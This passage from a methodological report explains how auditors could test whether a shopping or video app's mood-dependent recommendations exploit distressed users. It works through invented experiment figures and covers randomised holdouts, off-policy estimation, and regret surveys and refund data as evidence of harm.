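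Simulated behaviour is also cruder than real behaviour. *AutoLike* (2025) points out that auditors often write fixed scripts for their simulated users, such as liking every video with a certain hashtag. A real person who feels terrible may instead watch three gloomy videos, ring her sister and close the app. Platforms also don't always record what simulated users watch. When Amnesty International's partners checked TikTok's own records, 10 to 15% of the videos their automated accounts had watched were missing.

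### Advertisements and offers

None of these audits tested whether distressed users get more countdown sales. No published audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the ads or shopping offers shown to people in different emotional states, though a company may have done so privately. Almost all the evidence on what distressed people see is therefore about videos and posts, even though the worry about exploitation is largely about selling.

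The closest audit varied age instead of mood. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of simulated TikTok users in Germany, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21, with the same gender and the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming. Both used TikTok at the same time for an hour a day over ten days. Across all accounts, 1,346 of the 7,095 videos shown were commercial. To test whether TikTok matched these to users' interests, the researchers calculated a profiling effect: the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, minus the share on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests.

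The advertisements that companies bought from TikTok showed no profiling of minors, as EU law requires. But much of the selling happened in videos by influencers and brands that paid TikTok nothing. These videos closely matched minors' interests, with a profiling effect five to eight times as large as that of paid advertisements shown to adults. The effect was strongest when the creator had not disclosed that the video was commercial. The exact sizes are uncertain because there was only one pair per interest. Still, an audit of mood that examined only paid advertisements could miss most of the selling.

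The missing audit would use this design with a signal of distress in place of age. For now there are only reports from users. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* describes interviews in which some people with eating disorders said they felt "bombarded" with dieting and fitness advertisements after engaging with related material. They may be right, but people trying not to think about dieting will also notice such advertisements more.

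Official audits have not established what distressed users are shown. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that YouTube's auditors relied on advertisers being unable to target sensitive categories such as health, and that Meta's auditors relied on contracts that made advertisers responsible for their own data. Neither check would detect a delivery system that had learned by itself to show certain offers to unhappy people.

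Simulated users might not detect it either, because a system that learns from purchases may rely on what a person bought after earlier bad nights, and a new account has no such history. If the pairs received identical offers, the auditor could conclude that the signals they sent made no difference for new customers. The blanket buyer has shopped with the app for years, and the operator's logs hold what it has learned about her.

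## What comparison would show whom the difference serves?

The operator's logs record what the blanket buyer saw and bought on the nights she felt low, but not what she would have bought, or how she would have felt, if the app had ignored her mood. An auditor has to infer this from sessions in which the app behaved differently, and the answer depends on which behaviour the auditor chooses for comparison.

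### Two effects and their signs

Let $R$ be conversion in a session, which for the app is 1 if the user buys something and 0 if she doesn't. Let $W$ be her welfare by whichever standard the auditor has chosen. Among distressed users, the effects of a mood-dependent policy compared with a mood-blind one are

$$dR=E_{\text{dependent}}[R]-E_{\text{blind}}[R],\qquad dW=E_{\text{dependent}}[W]-E_{\text{blind}}[W].$$

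The auditor has to decide which sessions count as distressed before the app shows anything. If users report their mood only at the end, a policy that upsets calm people will push them into the distressed group and distort the comparison.

| | Users gain ($dW>0$) | Users lose ($dW<0$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator gains ($dR>0$)** | Quiet videos soothe people and keep them watching | Countdown offers sell things that people would not want on a better day |
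| **Operator loses ($dR<0$)** | A helpline number takes the place of an offer | The app hides the concert tickets that a tearful user had planned to buy |

The countdown offers are the most worrying case, because the operator profits from making its users worse off. The auditor would still want to know whether the sales depend on impaired judgement. A policy that helps users and reduces the operator's sales is hard to call exploitative, even if the operator hopes grateful customers will stay longer.

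If both effects are positive, the policy may still be exploitative. The operator may be charging an unfair price, like the seller of water in the desert. An average gain can also hide serious losses for a few people. A mood-blind policy may serve distressed people so badly that almost any alternative would improve on it.

The auditor also can't skip $dW$ and treat extra sales as a sign of satisfaction. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that advertisements may increase purchases by saving people the trouble of searching, or by persuading them to buy things they don't need.

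### The imaginary app's experiment

Suppose the app's operator assigns distressed sessions at random to two versions of the app, with these invented results:

| | Mood-dependent | Mood-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Distressed sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Slots with a countdown offer | 400 | 100 |
| Slots with another item | 600 | 900 |
| Purchases | 60 | 40 |

The purchase rates are 6% and 4%, so $dR$ is 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate.

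If each kind of item sells equally well in both versions, the totals also reveal how well. Let $x$ be the share of offers that lead to a purchase and $y$ the share of other items that do. Then

$$400x+600y=60,\qquad 100x+900y=40,$$

which gives $x=10\%$ and $y\approx3.3\%$. The mood-dependent version gave 300 more slots to offers, and each of those slots became 6.7 points more likely to produce a sale, which accounts for the 20 extra purchases.

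However, 20 is a net figure. If the offers put nobody off buying, there were exactly 20 marginal purchases. But the countdown may have put off some people who would have bought an ordinary item. At the extreme, it put off all 40 of them, and all 60 purchases were marginal. The list of sales doesn't show which purchases were marginal, so separate evidence is needed to tell whether the buyers regretted them.

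The operator also has to measure welfare. Suppose it asks users to rate their mood from 1 to 9, and an offer lowers the rating by 0.2 compared with any other item. The two versions differ in only 30% of slots, so $dW$ is $0.3\times(-0.2)$, or $-0.06$. That is very small compared with the ordinary variation in people's moods. *Personalizing digital mental health* (Figueroa, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.92 for ratings on the same scale in a trial of supportive text messages. With that much variation, the operator would need about 16,000 sessions per version for an 80% chance of detecting $dW$, but only about 1,900 for the same chance of detecting $dR$. An operator that stopped at 2,000 per version could truthfully report higher sales and no significant effect on wellbeing, although its experiment was far too small to detect one.

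Randomising the items themselves is more efficient. If each distressed session is equally likely to get an offer or another item, the full 0.2-point difference appears in the data, and about 1,450 sessions per item are enough. The auditor can then multiply the result by 0.3 to get $dW$, if offers affect mood equally in all distressed sessions.

### Building a version that ignores mood

Deleting the mood variable and retraining the system will not make it mood-blind if proxies for mood, such as the late hour or the deleted photo, remain.

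It can fail even without proxies. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo simulate a recommender that uses some feature of its users for a day. The engineers then drop the feature and retrain on that day's records. Because the feature had influenced both what people saw and whether they clicked, the retrained model misestimates which items work, and clicks fall. The problem lasts one day in this simulation, since the model learns only from the day before. But when two versions in an experiment learn from a shared log, the version without the feature keeps making mistakes for as long as the experiment runs.

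In the app, this mistake could expose distressed users to more offers. Suppose 1,000 of 7,000 sessions are distressed and the other 6,000 are calm. The original system shows offers in 400 of the distressed sessions and 300 of the calm ones. Distressed users buy as before, while calm users buy 2% of offers and 4% of other items.

| | Purchase rate in the logs | Rate if everyone saw this item |
|---|---|---|
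| Countdown offers | 46 of 700, or 6.6% | 3.1% |
| Other items | 248 of 6,300, or 3.9% | 3.9% |

Offers look better in the logs because the app showed them mainly to the people most likely to buy them. A model retrained without the mood variable would therefore show offers to everyone, including every distressed user. Compared with this mood-blind model, the original policy would look restrained, since it gives distressed users an offer only 40% of the time.

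A better method leaves the trained system alone and changes its inputs. In each session, the operator replaces the user's current mood signals with those from another of her sessions, chosen at random. Her chance of seeing item $i$ then becomes her own average over all her moods:

$$p_{\text{blind}}(i\mid u,c)=\sum_s P(s\mid u)\,q(i\mid u,c,s).$$

If the app shows offers in 40% of her distressed sessions and 5% of her calm ones, and one session in seven is distressed, this average is exactly 10%, the same as in the mood-blind arm of the experiment. The operator has to swap every signal that carries information about mood and draw on a long enough period, because someone who has been grieving for a month has few recent calm sessions.

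An auditor can then test whether the result is mood-blind. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, propose a test for any rule that requires an algorithm to behave similarly for two inputs that differ in one trait. The auditor must be able to run the algorithm on chosen inputs but does not need to see inside it. The auditor accounts for proxies by changing them along with the trait, although Cen and Shah leave open how to construct such pairs of inputs.

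In the simplest case, the auditor collects $m$ recommendations for a distressed input and $m$ for a calm one, and estimates the share of offers in each, $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\theta'$. The algorithm fails if

$$\frac{(\hat\theta-\hat\theta')^2}{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}\ \ge\ \frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_1(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the highest rate of false alarms that the auditor will accept. At 5%, the chi-squared value is 3.84, so with 1,000 recommendations per input the threshold is about 0.0077. A system that shows offers 40% of the time to distressed users and 5% to calm ones scores 0.51 and fails. One with shares of 12% and 10% scores 0.0038 and passes, though it may still be slightly mood-dependent. A larger sample would catch smaller gaps.

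### Randomising people

In a randomised holdout, the operator keeps a random group of users on the comparison policy for months or years. This can reveal harms that build up slowly, such as debt.

Since 2013, Facebook has withheld newsfeed advertisements from a random 0.5% of its users. In 2022, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked 53,083 users, some with advertisements and some without, whether they would give up Facebook for a month in return for a random sum between $5 and $100. They made a few of the offers real. The median user wanted $31.95 without advertisements and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $3.18.

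This is good evidence that newsfeed advertising makes little difference to how much the typical user values Facebook. It is weak evidence about distressed users, because advertisements could make life much worse for one user in twenty while barely changing the median. Response rates also differed between the groups. Among people who saw the invitation, 3.1% of those without advertisements completed the survey, compared with 2.4% of those who had them. If irritated users are more likely to ignore surveys, respondents will seem more contented than users as a whole. An audit of mood is especially prone to this bias, because a user upset by a countdown offer may close the app before rating anything.

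Outside researchers can build a comparison without the operator's help. For *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users to install a browser extension. After six weeks of observation, the extension began replacing some users' advertisements with ones that Facebook had shown to other people. In a control group, it replaced each advertisement with itself so that any technical side effects would be the same in both groups.

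Without targeting, clicks on advertisements fell by 0.25 standard deviations over the next six weeks. Over a longer period, people also spent 13% less time on Facebook. But the amount they wanted for giving it up for four weeks did not change. Targeting therefore seems to have raised conversion without any detectable effect on welfare, at least as measured by how much people want to keep Facebook. That measure would miss the regret of a user who values Facebook just as highly but wishes she hadn't bought what its advertisements led her to buy.

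A similar extension could test mood by replacing the advertisements a user receives in distressed sessions with ones she received on calmer days. Researchers can also replace a platform's ranking of posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) assigned 9,386 consenting users to the default ranking or one of five alternatives, and measured both their experiences and their active time. However, the platform may react to these methods. Facebook started supplying less targeted advertisements to the people whose advertisements the earlier extension had replaced, presumably because its system had learned from their behaviour.

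### Randomising moments

Comparing the nights when a user saw an offer with the nights when the same user didn't removes differences between people, such as income and personality. But *Realizing the potential of mobile interventions for education* explains that this comparison doesn't remove differences from one moment to the next. For example, an argument with her sister might lead her to delete a photo, which triggers an offer, and also spoil her mood for the rest of the evening.

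A micro-randomised trial solves this by randomising the same person repeatedly. Each day for 60 days, Figueroa and colleagues randomly sent 373 adults in the United States one of six kinds of supportive message or none, at one of three times of day. Three hours later they asked for a mood rating. On average, no kind of message raised mood by more than about 0.05 points. The standard errors were also about 0.05, so average effects as large as 0.2 are unlikely.

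The wider study's 1,121 participants included groups that received messages chosen by an algorithm, messages chosen at random, or no supportive messages. Over the 60 days, participants' symptoms of depression fell by 25% and their anxiety by 24%, but the three groups did not differ significantly. Without the group that received no supportive messages, the improvement might have looked like proof that the messages worked.

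An auditor could run the same kind of trial on the app by randomly showing an offer, an ordinary item or a breathing exercise in each session where the user is distressed. This would measure effects over a few hours well, but it would be less suited to slow effects, because a user who buys a blanket on Monday has less money on Tuesday, whatever she sees then. A holdout is better for slow effects because it keeps each user on the same policy throughout.

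### Estimating the comparison from logs

An auditor may not need a new experiment if the app already randomises some recommendations, for example to try out new items. Off-policy estimation uses records collected under one policy to estimate what would have happened under another.

For a distressed user in a given context, average welfare under the new policy is

$$E_{\text{new}}[W]=\sum_i p_{\text{new}}(i)\,E[W\mid i].$$

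Multiplying and dividing each term by the probability under the logged policy gives

$$E_{\text{new}}[W]=\sum_i p_{\text{logged}}(i)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(i)}{p_{\text{logged}}(i)}\,E[W\mid i]
=E_{\text{logged}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(i)}{p_{\text{logged}}(i)}\,W\right].$$

The auditor can therefore average the recorded outcomes, weighting each by $p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{logged}}$, so that items the new policy would show more often count for more.

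| | Logged probability | Mood-blind probability | Weight | Mood change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown offer | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.2 |
| Other item | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 |

The average mood change in the logs is $0.4\times(-0.2)=-0.08$. The estimate under the mood-blind policy is $0.4\times0.25\times(-0.2)=-0.02$, so $dW=-0.08-(-0.02)=-0.06$. Applying the same weights to the purchase rates of 10% and 3.3% gives 40 purchases per 1,000 sessions, as in the experiment.

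The method fails if the logged policy never varies. If the app had always shown offers to distressed users, the logs would contain no distressed user who saw anything else, and no weighting could fix this. Very little variation is almost as bad. If other items appeared in 1% of distressed sessions, each of those sessions would get a weight of 90, and ten sessions out of 1,000 would account for nine-tenths of the total weight.

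It also fails if an unrecorded mood affects both what the app shows and how the user feels afterwards. Suppose half of the distressed sessions are severe, and the app detects the severity from typing speed but doesn't record it. The app shows offers in 70% of severe sessions and 10% of milder ones, which still makes 40% overall. Suppose also that people in severe sessions improve by 0.4 points whatever they see, because they started so low, while those in milder sessions stay the same. The recorded improvement is then 0.35 after offers and 0.1 after other items. The true $dW$ is zero, but with the weights from the table the auditor would estimate that the mood-dependent policy improves mood by 0.075 points.

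Jeunen and London (2023) show in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* that the usual checks miss this error. One check is whether the weights average 1. They prove that the weights always pass this check when the analyst estimates the logged probabilities by counting how often each item appeared, even if a hidden variable affected the data. In the example, the average is $0.4\times0.25+0.6\times1.5=1$.

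In the paper's example, a niche item earns 1 from the users it suits and nothing from the rest, while another item earns 0.7 from everyone. If the two groups of users are equally large and the system matches them correctly nine times in ten, the niche item appears to earn 0.9, so an auditor would wrongly pick it over the other item, even though it would earn only 0.5 if everyone saw it.

The app can remedy this by storing the probability it actually used each time it showed an item. The auditor can then evaluate a mood-blind policy without the hidden typing score, as long as the stored probabilities reflect it. An operator that didn't store these probabilities at the time usually can't reconstruct them later.

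### Compared with what?

A mood-blind policy isolates the effect of responding to mood, but an auditor cannot use it to judge how well the app could have treated a distressed user. Suppose the app has two equally good breathing exercises, one free and one that costs £6, and either is worth £9 to a distressed user. A mood-blind version would show her socks, which leave her no better or worse off. The mood-dependent version shows her the paid exercise, and she buys it.

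| Baseline | What she would have received | Her gain under the baseline | $dW$ of the actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood-blind | Socks | £0 | +£3 |
| Best for the user | The free exercise | £9 | −£6 |
| Profit removed from the objective | Probably the free exercise | £9 | −£6 |

The app passes the first comparison because the user gains £3 and the operator earns £6, but it fails the second because it could have given her the same relief for free.

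In a simulation, researchers can calculate what is best for the user. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) compares several recommenders with an "oracle" that has access to every simulated person's true preferences, including how much they value their time. The oracle sets an upper limit on how much any recommender could help. Auditors studying real people don't have this knowledge. Even if they did, a large shortfall from that limit might be a sign of neglect, but it wouldn't be enough to show exploitation. Most respectable shops would fall short too, and a bookseller doesn't exploit a customer by failing to mention that the library has the book.

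To find out whether profit explains the shortfall, the operator can retrain the same system without revenue in its objective. If the retrained system shows the free exercise instead of the paid one, the pursuit of revenue probably caused the original choice. The objective must still include some other goal, such as how users rate the session the next day, or the system will have nothing to optimise.

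In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of comparison on 1,000 simulated users. Their recommender earns rewards for engagement and for helping users out of negative emotions. When they removed the engagement reward, the number of negative days, the recovery time and the engagement score stayed the same, though average emotion became slightly more negative. Removing the emotional reward raised the number of negative days only from 14.98 to 15.45. Recovery became slightly faster, taking 7.74 days instead of 7.82, although Jain and colleagues say it slowed. A larger problem is that their system inferred emotions from engagement, for instance labelling heavy scrolling with little watching as stress. The experiment shows how to remove one goal at a time but offers little evidence about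 real people's feelings.

Giving a few users a profit-free version also differs from removing profit for everyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note of their holdout that if nobody on Facebook saw advertisements, the products, prices and content available to everyone would change. Without revenue, the imaginary app might have no breathing exercises.

Another possible baseline is what the user would see without the platform's selection, such as a chronological timeline, which Cen and Mądry (2023) suggest in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*. This works for posts from accounts that people follow, but a shop with a million products has no natural equivalent. For most audits of mood, the mood-blind policy should be the main comparison, because it shows what responding to distress changed. The profit-free version is the best second comparison when both $dR$ and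 $dW$ are positive, since it can show whether users are paying for help that the operator could have given more cheaply.

### Harm hidden by an average

Suppose that a week later, 70% of users under the mood-blind policy say they are glad about what the app showed them, compared with 72% under the mood-dependent one. The difference could be a small improvement, or it could mean that the mood-dependent policy pleased 30% of all users, who would otherwise have been unhappy, and let down another 28%, who would otherwise have been glad.

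No experiment can settle this completely, because nobody experiences both policies in the same session. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, shows how far the data can narrow it down. If a share $a$ of users has a good outcome under the old policy and a share $b$ under the new one, the share $h$ whom the new policy harms must satisfy

$$\max(a-b,\,0)\ \le\ h\ \le\ \min(a,\,1-b).$$

Here $h$ could be anything from 0 to 28%. The same reasoning gives the range of 20 to 60 marginal purchases in the app's experiment.

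Information about users can tighten the range. Suppose a fifth of them were overdrawn before the experiment. In that group, the share who are glad falls from 70% to 50%, while among the rest it rises from 70% to 77.5%. The average is still 72%, but at least 20% of the overdrawn group, or 4% of all users, must be worse off. The operator could stop using the policy on overdrawn users and keep it for the rest.

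Splitting users into groups can also make harms or benefits appear by chance. Figueroa and colleagues found no average effect of their messages, but two of the six kinds seemed to improve mood when people in poorer health received them in the morning. That benefit may be real and useful, but it may also be due to chance, because the researchers tested six kinds of message against several participant characteristics and the time of day. Before the experiment, an auditor should therefore name the groups of most concern, such as people in debt or under 18, and recruit enough of them to detect harm.

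### Experimenting on people who feel terrible

An operator that already shows countdown offers to distressed people is exposing them to an untested treatment, so randomising what they see is less callous than it sounds. The auditor can keep the added risk low by starting with existing logs. If the logs are not enough, the experiment can cut the offer rate from 40% to 10% for some users and leave everyone else on the current policy, so that nobody sees more offers than they otherwise would. The auditor can also agree in advance to stop the trial early if users on the current policy are clearly doing worse.

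The experiment should exclude some moments. *MCMTC*, a framework for choosing experimental designs for digital health tools, describes a trial in which a phone randomly does or doesn't send a prompt to people trying to stop smoking, but never sends one while they are driving. Similarly, if somebody searches for ways to end their life, the app should always show the helpline. The trial then cannot measure how well the helpline works, and neither can off-policy estimation, because the logs contain no comparable user who didn't see it.

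Consent is harder to get, because a distressed person is poorly placed to decide whether to join a study. The operator should therefore ask on an ordinary day and make it easy to leave. University ethics boards approved the studies by Figueroa and colleagues and by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, but no such board reviewed the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Withholding advertisements from people is unlikely to hurt them, but a trial that singles out distressed users for different sales pressure needs independent review.

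Participants should know that the app may vary its recommendations, but not which version they have, because their expectations could affect how they report feeling. In a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to court filings described in Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025). IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026) reports that Meta's spokesman called the study a pilot and said it had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it. Expectations could have produced some of the improvement, because participants knew they had given up Facebook. A user in a mood-blind arm would see an ordinary feed and have little reason to expect to feel better.

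The filings also allege that Meta stopped the research because it disliked the results, and that staff privately assured an executive that the conclusions were valid. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. An operator can avoid such suspicion, and protect users from a self-serving change of plan, by registering the experiment's design and size publicly beforehand and giving an outside auditor the data as they come in.

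## What can regret and refunds tell an audit?

An auditor running an experiment on the imaginary app can count purchases within minutes, but also has to find out whether the purchases left buyers better off. The auditor can ask buyers later how they feel about the purchase, or check whether they asked for a refund.

Regret is a later judgement that one should have chosen otherwise. *Reflect, not Regret*, by Cho, Choi and colleagues, uses a more exact definition from economics, in which a person may regret a choice when she got less from it than the most she thinks an alternative could have given her. A student can enjoy an hour of videos and still regret it because she has an exam in the morning. She can also hate a film without regretting it, if she had nothing better to do.

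Regret also depends on which alternatives a person knows about. The user who paid £6 for a breathing exercise has no reason to regret it until she discovers that the app had an equally good one for free.

*What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports a further distinction from psychology, between outcome regret and process regret. Outcome regret is about how things turned out, such as the blanket being scratchy, while process regret is about how the person decided, such as a buyer saying she panicked because the clock was running. Process regret is better evidence of impaired judgement, so an auditor who asks people whether they regret a purchase should also ask why.

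### Regretted videos, sessions and treats

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) is the largest collection of regrets about recommendations. For the study, 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension for reporting videos. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 1,662 of them filed 3,362 reports. They reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos YouTube recommended and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching.

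Mozilla also emphasises that 71% of the reports concerned recommended videos. The journalist Casey Newton objected, according to Tubefilter, that recommendations account for most viewing time, so most regrets would come from them anyway. Mozilla's report gives their share of viewing time as 70%, almost the same as their share of reports. The comparison of rates avoids this problem because it adjusts for how many videos people watched. But people who search for a video already know they want something like it, so they would probably report fewer of those videos even if YouTube's recommendations were good.

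Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined, and many of the reports look more like complaints than regrets. A volunteer who reports a racist video probably means that YouTube should not have recommended it, not that she should have chosen differently. Over 95% of the volunteers reported nothing, and we can't tell how many of them had nothing to report.

Studies of phone use reduce this problem by asking people about a sample of everything they do. Cho and colleagues followed 29 Android users, aged 19 to 27, for a week. After some of their sessions on Instagram, Facebook, YouTube or the messaging app KakaoTalk, the screen showed a timeline of what they had just done, and they marked any part they regretted. They answered 4,069 of 4,246 prompts and regretted all or part of 26.5% of those sessions. The share was lowest on KakaoTalk, at 18.1%, and highest on Instagram, at 41.9%. In 60% of the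 regretted sessions, they regretted only part of what they had done, which a yes-or-no question about a whole evening would miss.

Guo and colleagues asked 17 adults in the United States about 3,946 uses of apps. At eight each evening, they showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing. Participants most regretted opening an app for no particular reason. On social media, they regretted recommended content and comments more than searching or messaging. One participant regretted using Facebook less when taking a deliberate break than when avoiding a task, so the same behaviour can lead to different amounts of regret.

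*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 1,445 social media sessions, collected from 21 people over a week. The time people stayed beyond what they had intended predicted regret about twice as strongly as the length of the session, which mattered little when the researchers considered both together. However, participants reported their original intention after the session, in the same survey as their regret, so regretting a session may have led them to remember meaning to leave sooner.

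Ahmed and colleagues also found that regret was about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for sessions between midnight and 10 a.m., even after adjusting for session length. The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.58, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If shopping follows the same pattern, an auditor who compares late-night customers with daytime ones will find more regret at night even if the app shows both groups the same items.

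About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person, and 20% was between people. Some of the 80% will be noise in the ratings, but the split is still a good reason to ask about particular sessions instead of looking for users prone to regret.

The evidence on purchases people make to cheer themselves up is older and more limited, and it doesn't support the suspicion that people usually regret them. Atalay and Meloy (2011), in *Retail therapy*, found no link between regret or guilt and unplanned purchases made to repair a bad mood. In their diary study, which Rick and colleagues cite, 69 undergraduates recorded their purchases, moods and regrets twice, two weeks apart, according to the British Psychological Society. All of them had bought themselves a treat, and low mood had prompted 62% of these purchases.

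These students were describing treats, mostly clothes, from memory, and the study did not test countdowns or targeted offers, so it cannot show that people are happy with what an app sells them at midnight. But an auditor should not assume that people regret a purchase just because they were sad when they made it.

### Counting the regrets that a policy causes

The app's experiment compared 1,000 distressed sessions under each policy. Suppose the operator asks every buyer about regret a week later and they all answer, with these invented results:

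| | Mood-dependent | Mood-blind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Share that buyers regret | 45% | 25% | |
| Regretted purchases | 27 | 10 | 17 |
| Other purchases | 33 | 30 | 3 |

The operator could truthfully announce that most of its distressed customers do not regret what they bought. Yet its policy led to 20 extra purchases and 17 extra regrets. If it did not change how people felt about the purchases they would have made anyway, buyers regretted 17 of the 20 marginal purchases, or 85%. For $N$ purchases with a regret rate of $r$, the calculation is

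$$r_{\text{marginal}}=\frac{N_{\text{dependent}}\,r_{\text{dependent}}-N_{\text{blind}}\,r_{\text{blind}}}{N_{\text{dependent}}-N_{\text{blind}}}.$$

This figure matters more than the average because the average includes purchases that the policy did not cause. Suppose the app also makes 1,000 sales elsewhere, with a regret rate of 25%. Adding 20 marginal purchases, of which buyers regret 17, raises the overall rate only to 26.2%. An auditor looking at the overall rate would probably notice nothing, even though buyers regret 85% of the purchases the policy causes.

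A high marginal rate doesn't measure how much each person gained or lost. If each of the 17 regretful buyers loses $L$ and each of the other 3 gains $G$, the 20 purchases help buyers on balance only when $3G>17L$. The contented buyers would have to gain almost six times as much as the regretful ones lose. That is possible for something that gets a person through a terrible night, but it seems unlikely for a blanket.

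The 85% estimate also assumes that the countdown put nobody off. Suppose it drove away ten people who would have bought an ordinary item, and a quarter of them would have regretted it. There would then be 30 marginal purchases, and buyers would regret about 19.5 of them, or 65%. The estimate would also fall to 65% if hurrying people raised the regret rate from 25% to 35% on the 40 purchases they would have made anyway. Those purchases would then account for 14 regrets, leaving 13 for the 20 marginal ones.

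The 17 extra regrets do not depend on these assumptions, because they are the difference between two randomised groups. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about 5 to 29. The percentage is much less certain. If the true number of extra contented buyers were 15, the experiment could easily have found three by chance, and the share with regrets would be 53% rather than 85%. An auditor should therefore report the extra regrets per 1,000 sessions first, then the marginal percentage with its assumptions.

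### When regret misleads

Users may regret a choice because of something they learned later. A user who buys a coat for £60 on Monday may regret it when the shop cuts the price to £40 on Friday, even if the purchase was sensible when she made it. The auditor can ask whether she would make the same choice again knowing only what she knew then, though people find it hard to set aside what they have learned since. In a randomised experiment, ordinary bad luck should be about equally common in both groups. But if prices fall mainly after countdown offers, the policy partly causes the regret, and the auditor should count it.

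People who are still low when the survey arrives may also judge their purchases too harshly. Suppose this adds four percentage points to the regret rate in both versions of the app. The true rates would then be 41% and 21%, and the marginal rate would be 81%, not 85%. The randomised comparison barely changes because both groups started out distressed. But if the auditor compared distressed buyers with calm ones, low mood would raise reported regret mainly in the distressed group, and the auditor might mistake this for harm. Some buyers may instead defend a purchase to avoid admitting a mistake, which would make regret look rarer than it is.

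Non-response is a larger problem. Cho and colleagues got answers to 95.8% of their prompts from people who had agreed to take part in a study, but an app that emails its customers a week later will get far fewer. If half the buyers reply and 45% of those regret their purchase, the regret rate among all buyers could be anywhere from 22.5% to 72.5%. The auditor can narrow this range by paying a random sample of the buyers who didn't reply to answer.

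The right time to ask depends on what people might regret. Cho and colleagues wanted immediate regret, so their prompt vanished after five minutes. Guo and colleagues waited until the evening because they thought people needed time to reflect. Ahmed and colleagues found no relation between regret and how long people took to answer, but they kept only answers given within an hour.

None of these delays is long enough for the blanket purchase. The blanket arrives on Thursday, but the overdraft charge may not appear until the end of the month. Mozilla notes that some regrets about YouTube emerge only after weeks or months of recommendations. An auditor could ask buyers whether they regret the purchase once after delivery and again after the next bill, and decide beforehand which answer to use for the main comparison.

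People also regret things they failed to do. Research by the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, which Guo and colleagues summarise, suggests that people regret their actions more in the short term and their inactions more in the long term. A survey after one week will therefore tend to favour a policy that withholds things over one that sells them. For example, an app that showed distressed users nothing would produce no regretted purchases.

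Auditors can partly correct this by asking people who bought nothing whether they wish they had acted differently. The answers would reveal the disappointment of the tearful user who missed the concert tickets because the app hid them. But a regret survey is poor at detecting neglect, because someone in debt who never learned that free advice existed can't say she regrets not getting it.

### Who asks for a refund?

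A refund usually takes some effort, so it can be a stronger sign of regret than a survey answer. Returns can also show that a passing state influenced a purchase. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) examines catalogue orders for cold-weather items. It estimates that the probability of a return was 3.95% higher when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. If this is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a return rate of 10% would rise to about 10.4%.

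The effect is small, but the comparison is clever because customers don't control the weather, and the temperature on the day of the order should make little difference to how hard the parcel is to return later. Conlin and colleagues conclude that the current weather influences people too much because people underestimate how much their tastes will change.

Distress is harder to study in this way because it can affect both the purchase and the refund. If we ignore faulty goods and other reasons for sending things back,

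$$\text{refund rate}=\text{regret rate}\times\text{share of regretful buyers who claim}.$$

Suppose calm buyers regret 25% of their purchases and claim refunds for 30% of those, while distressed buyers regret 45% but claim refunds for only 15% of those.

| | Regret rate | Regretful buyers who claim | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed buyers | 45% | 15% | 6.75% |
| Calm buyers | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |

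Distressed buyers regret their purchases almost twice as often as calm buyers, but look slightly more satisfied in the refund records. With these regret rates, they look more satisfied whenever their claiming rate is less than 25/45, or about 56%, of the calm buyers' rate.

The claiming rates are invented. Someone who can barely get out of bed may plausibly put off finding a receipt and packing a parcel until the deadline has passed, but a distressed person who is short of money may claim more promptly than most. An auditor has to measure how distress affects claiming rather than assume it.

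Platforms already have evidence that people seldom complain unprompted. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, analysed a month of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform where users can flag videos they do not want. About 29% of users flagged anything, and over 95% of those users flagged at most one video in every hundred they saw. Flagging takes several taps, so people may skip a video instead. Nearly 9% of the users who flagged videos flagged at least one on a second viewing after letting it pass the first time, so not flagging a video is weak evidence that someone wanted to see it. The study does not compare distressed and calm users.

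The claiming bias is less severe when the auditor compares two policies for distressed users. If 15% of regretful buyers claim refunds under both policies, the app's experiment should produce about 4 refunds in the mood-dependent version and 1.5 in the mood-blind one. Refunds would correctly show more regret in the mood-dependent version, but the difference equals only 13% of the 20 extra purchases, while buyers regret 85% of them. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in refunds, the experiment would need about 6,700 sessions per version, compared with about 1,000 for the difference in regrets if everyone answered the survey. If countdown offers are non-refundable, the mood-dependent version could produce fewer refunds than the mood-blind one.

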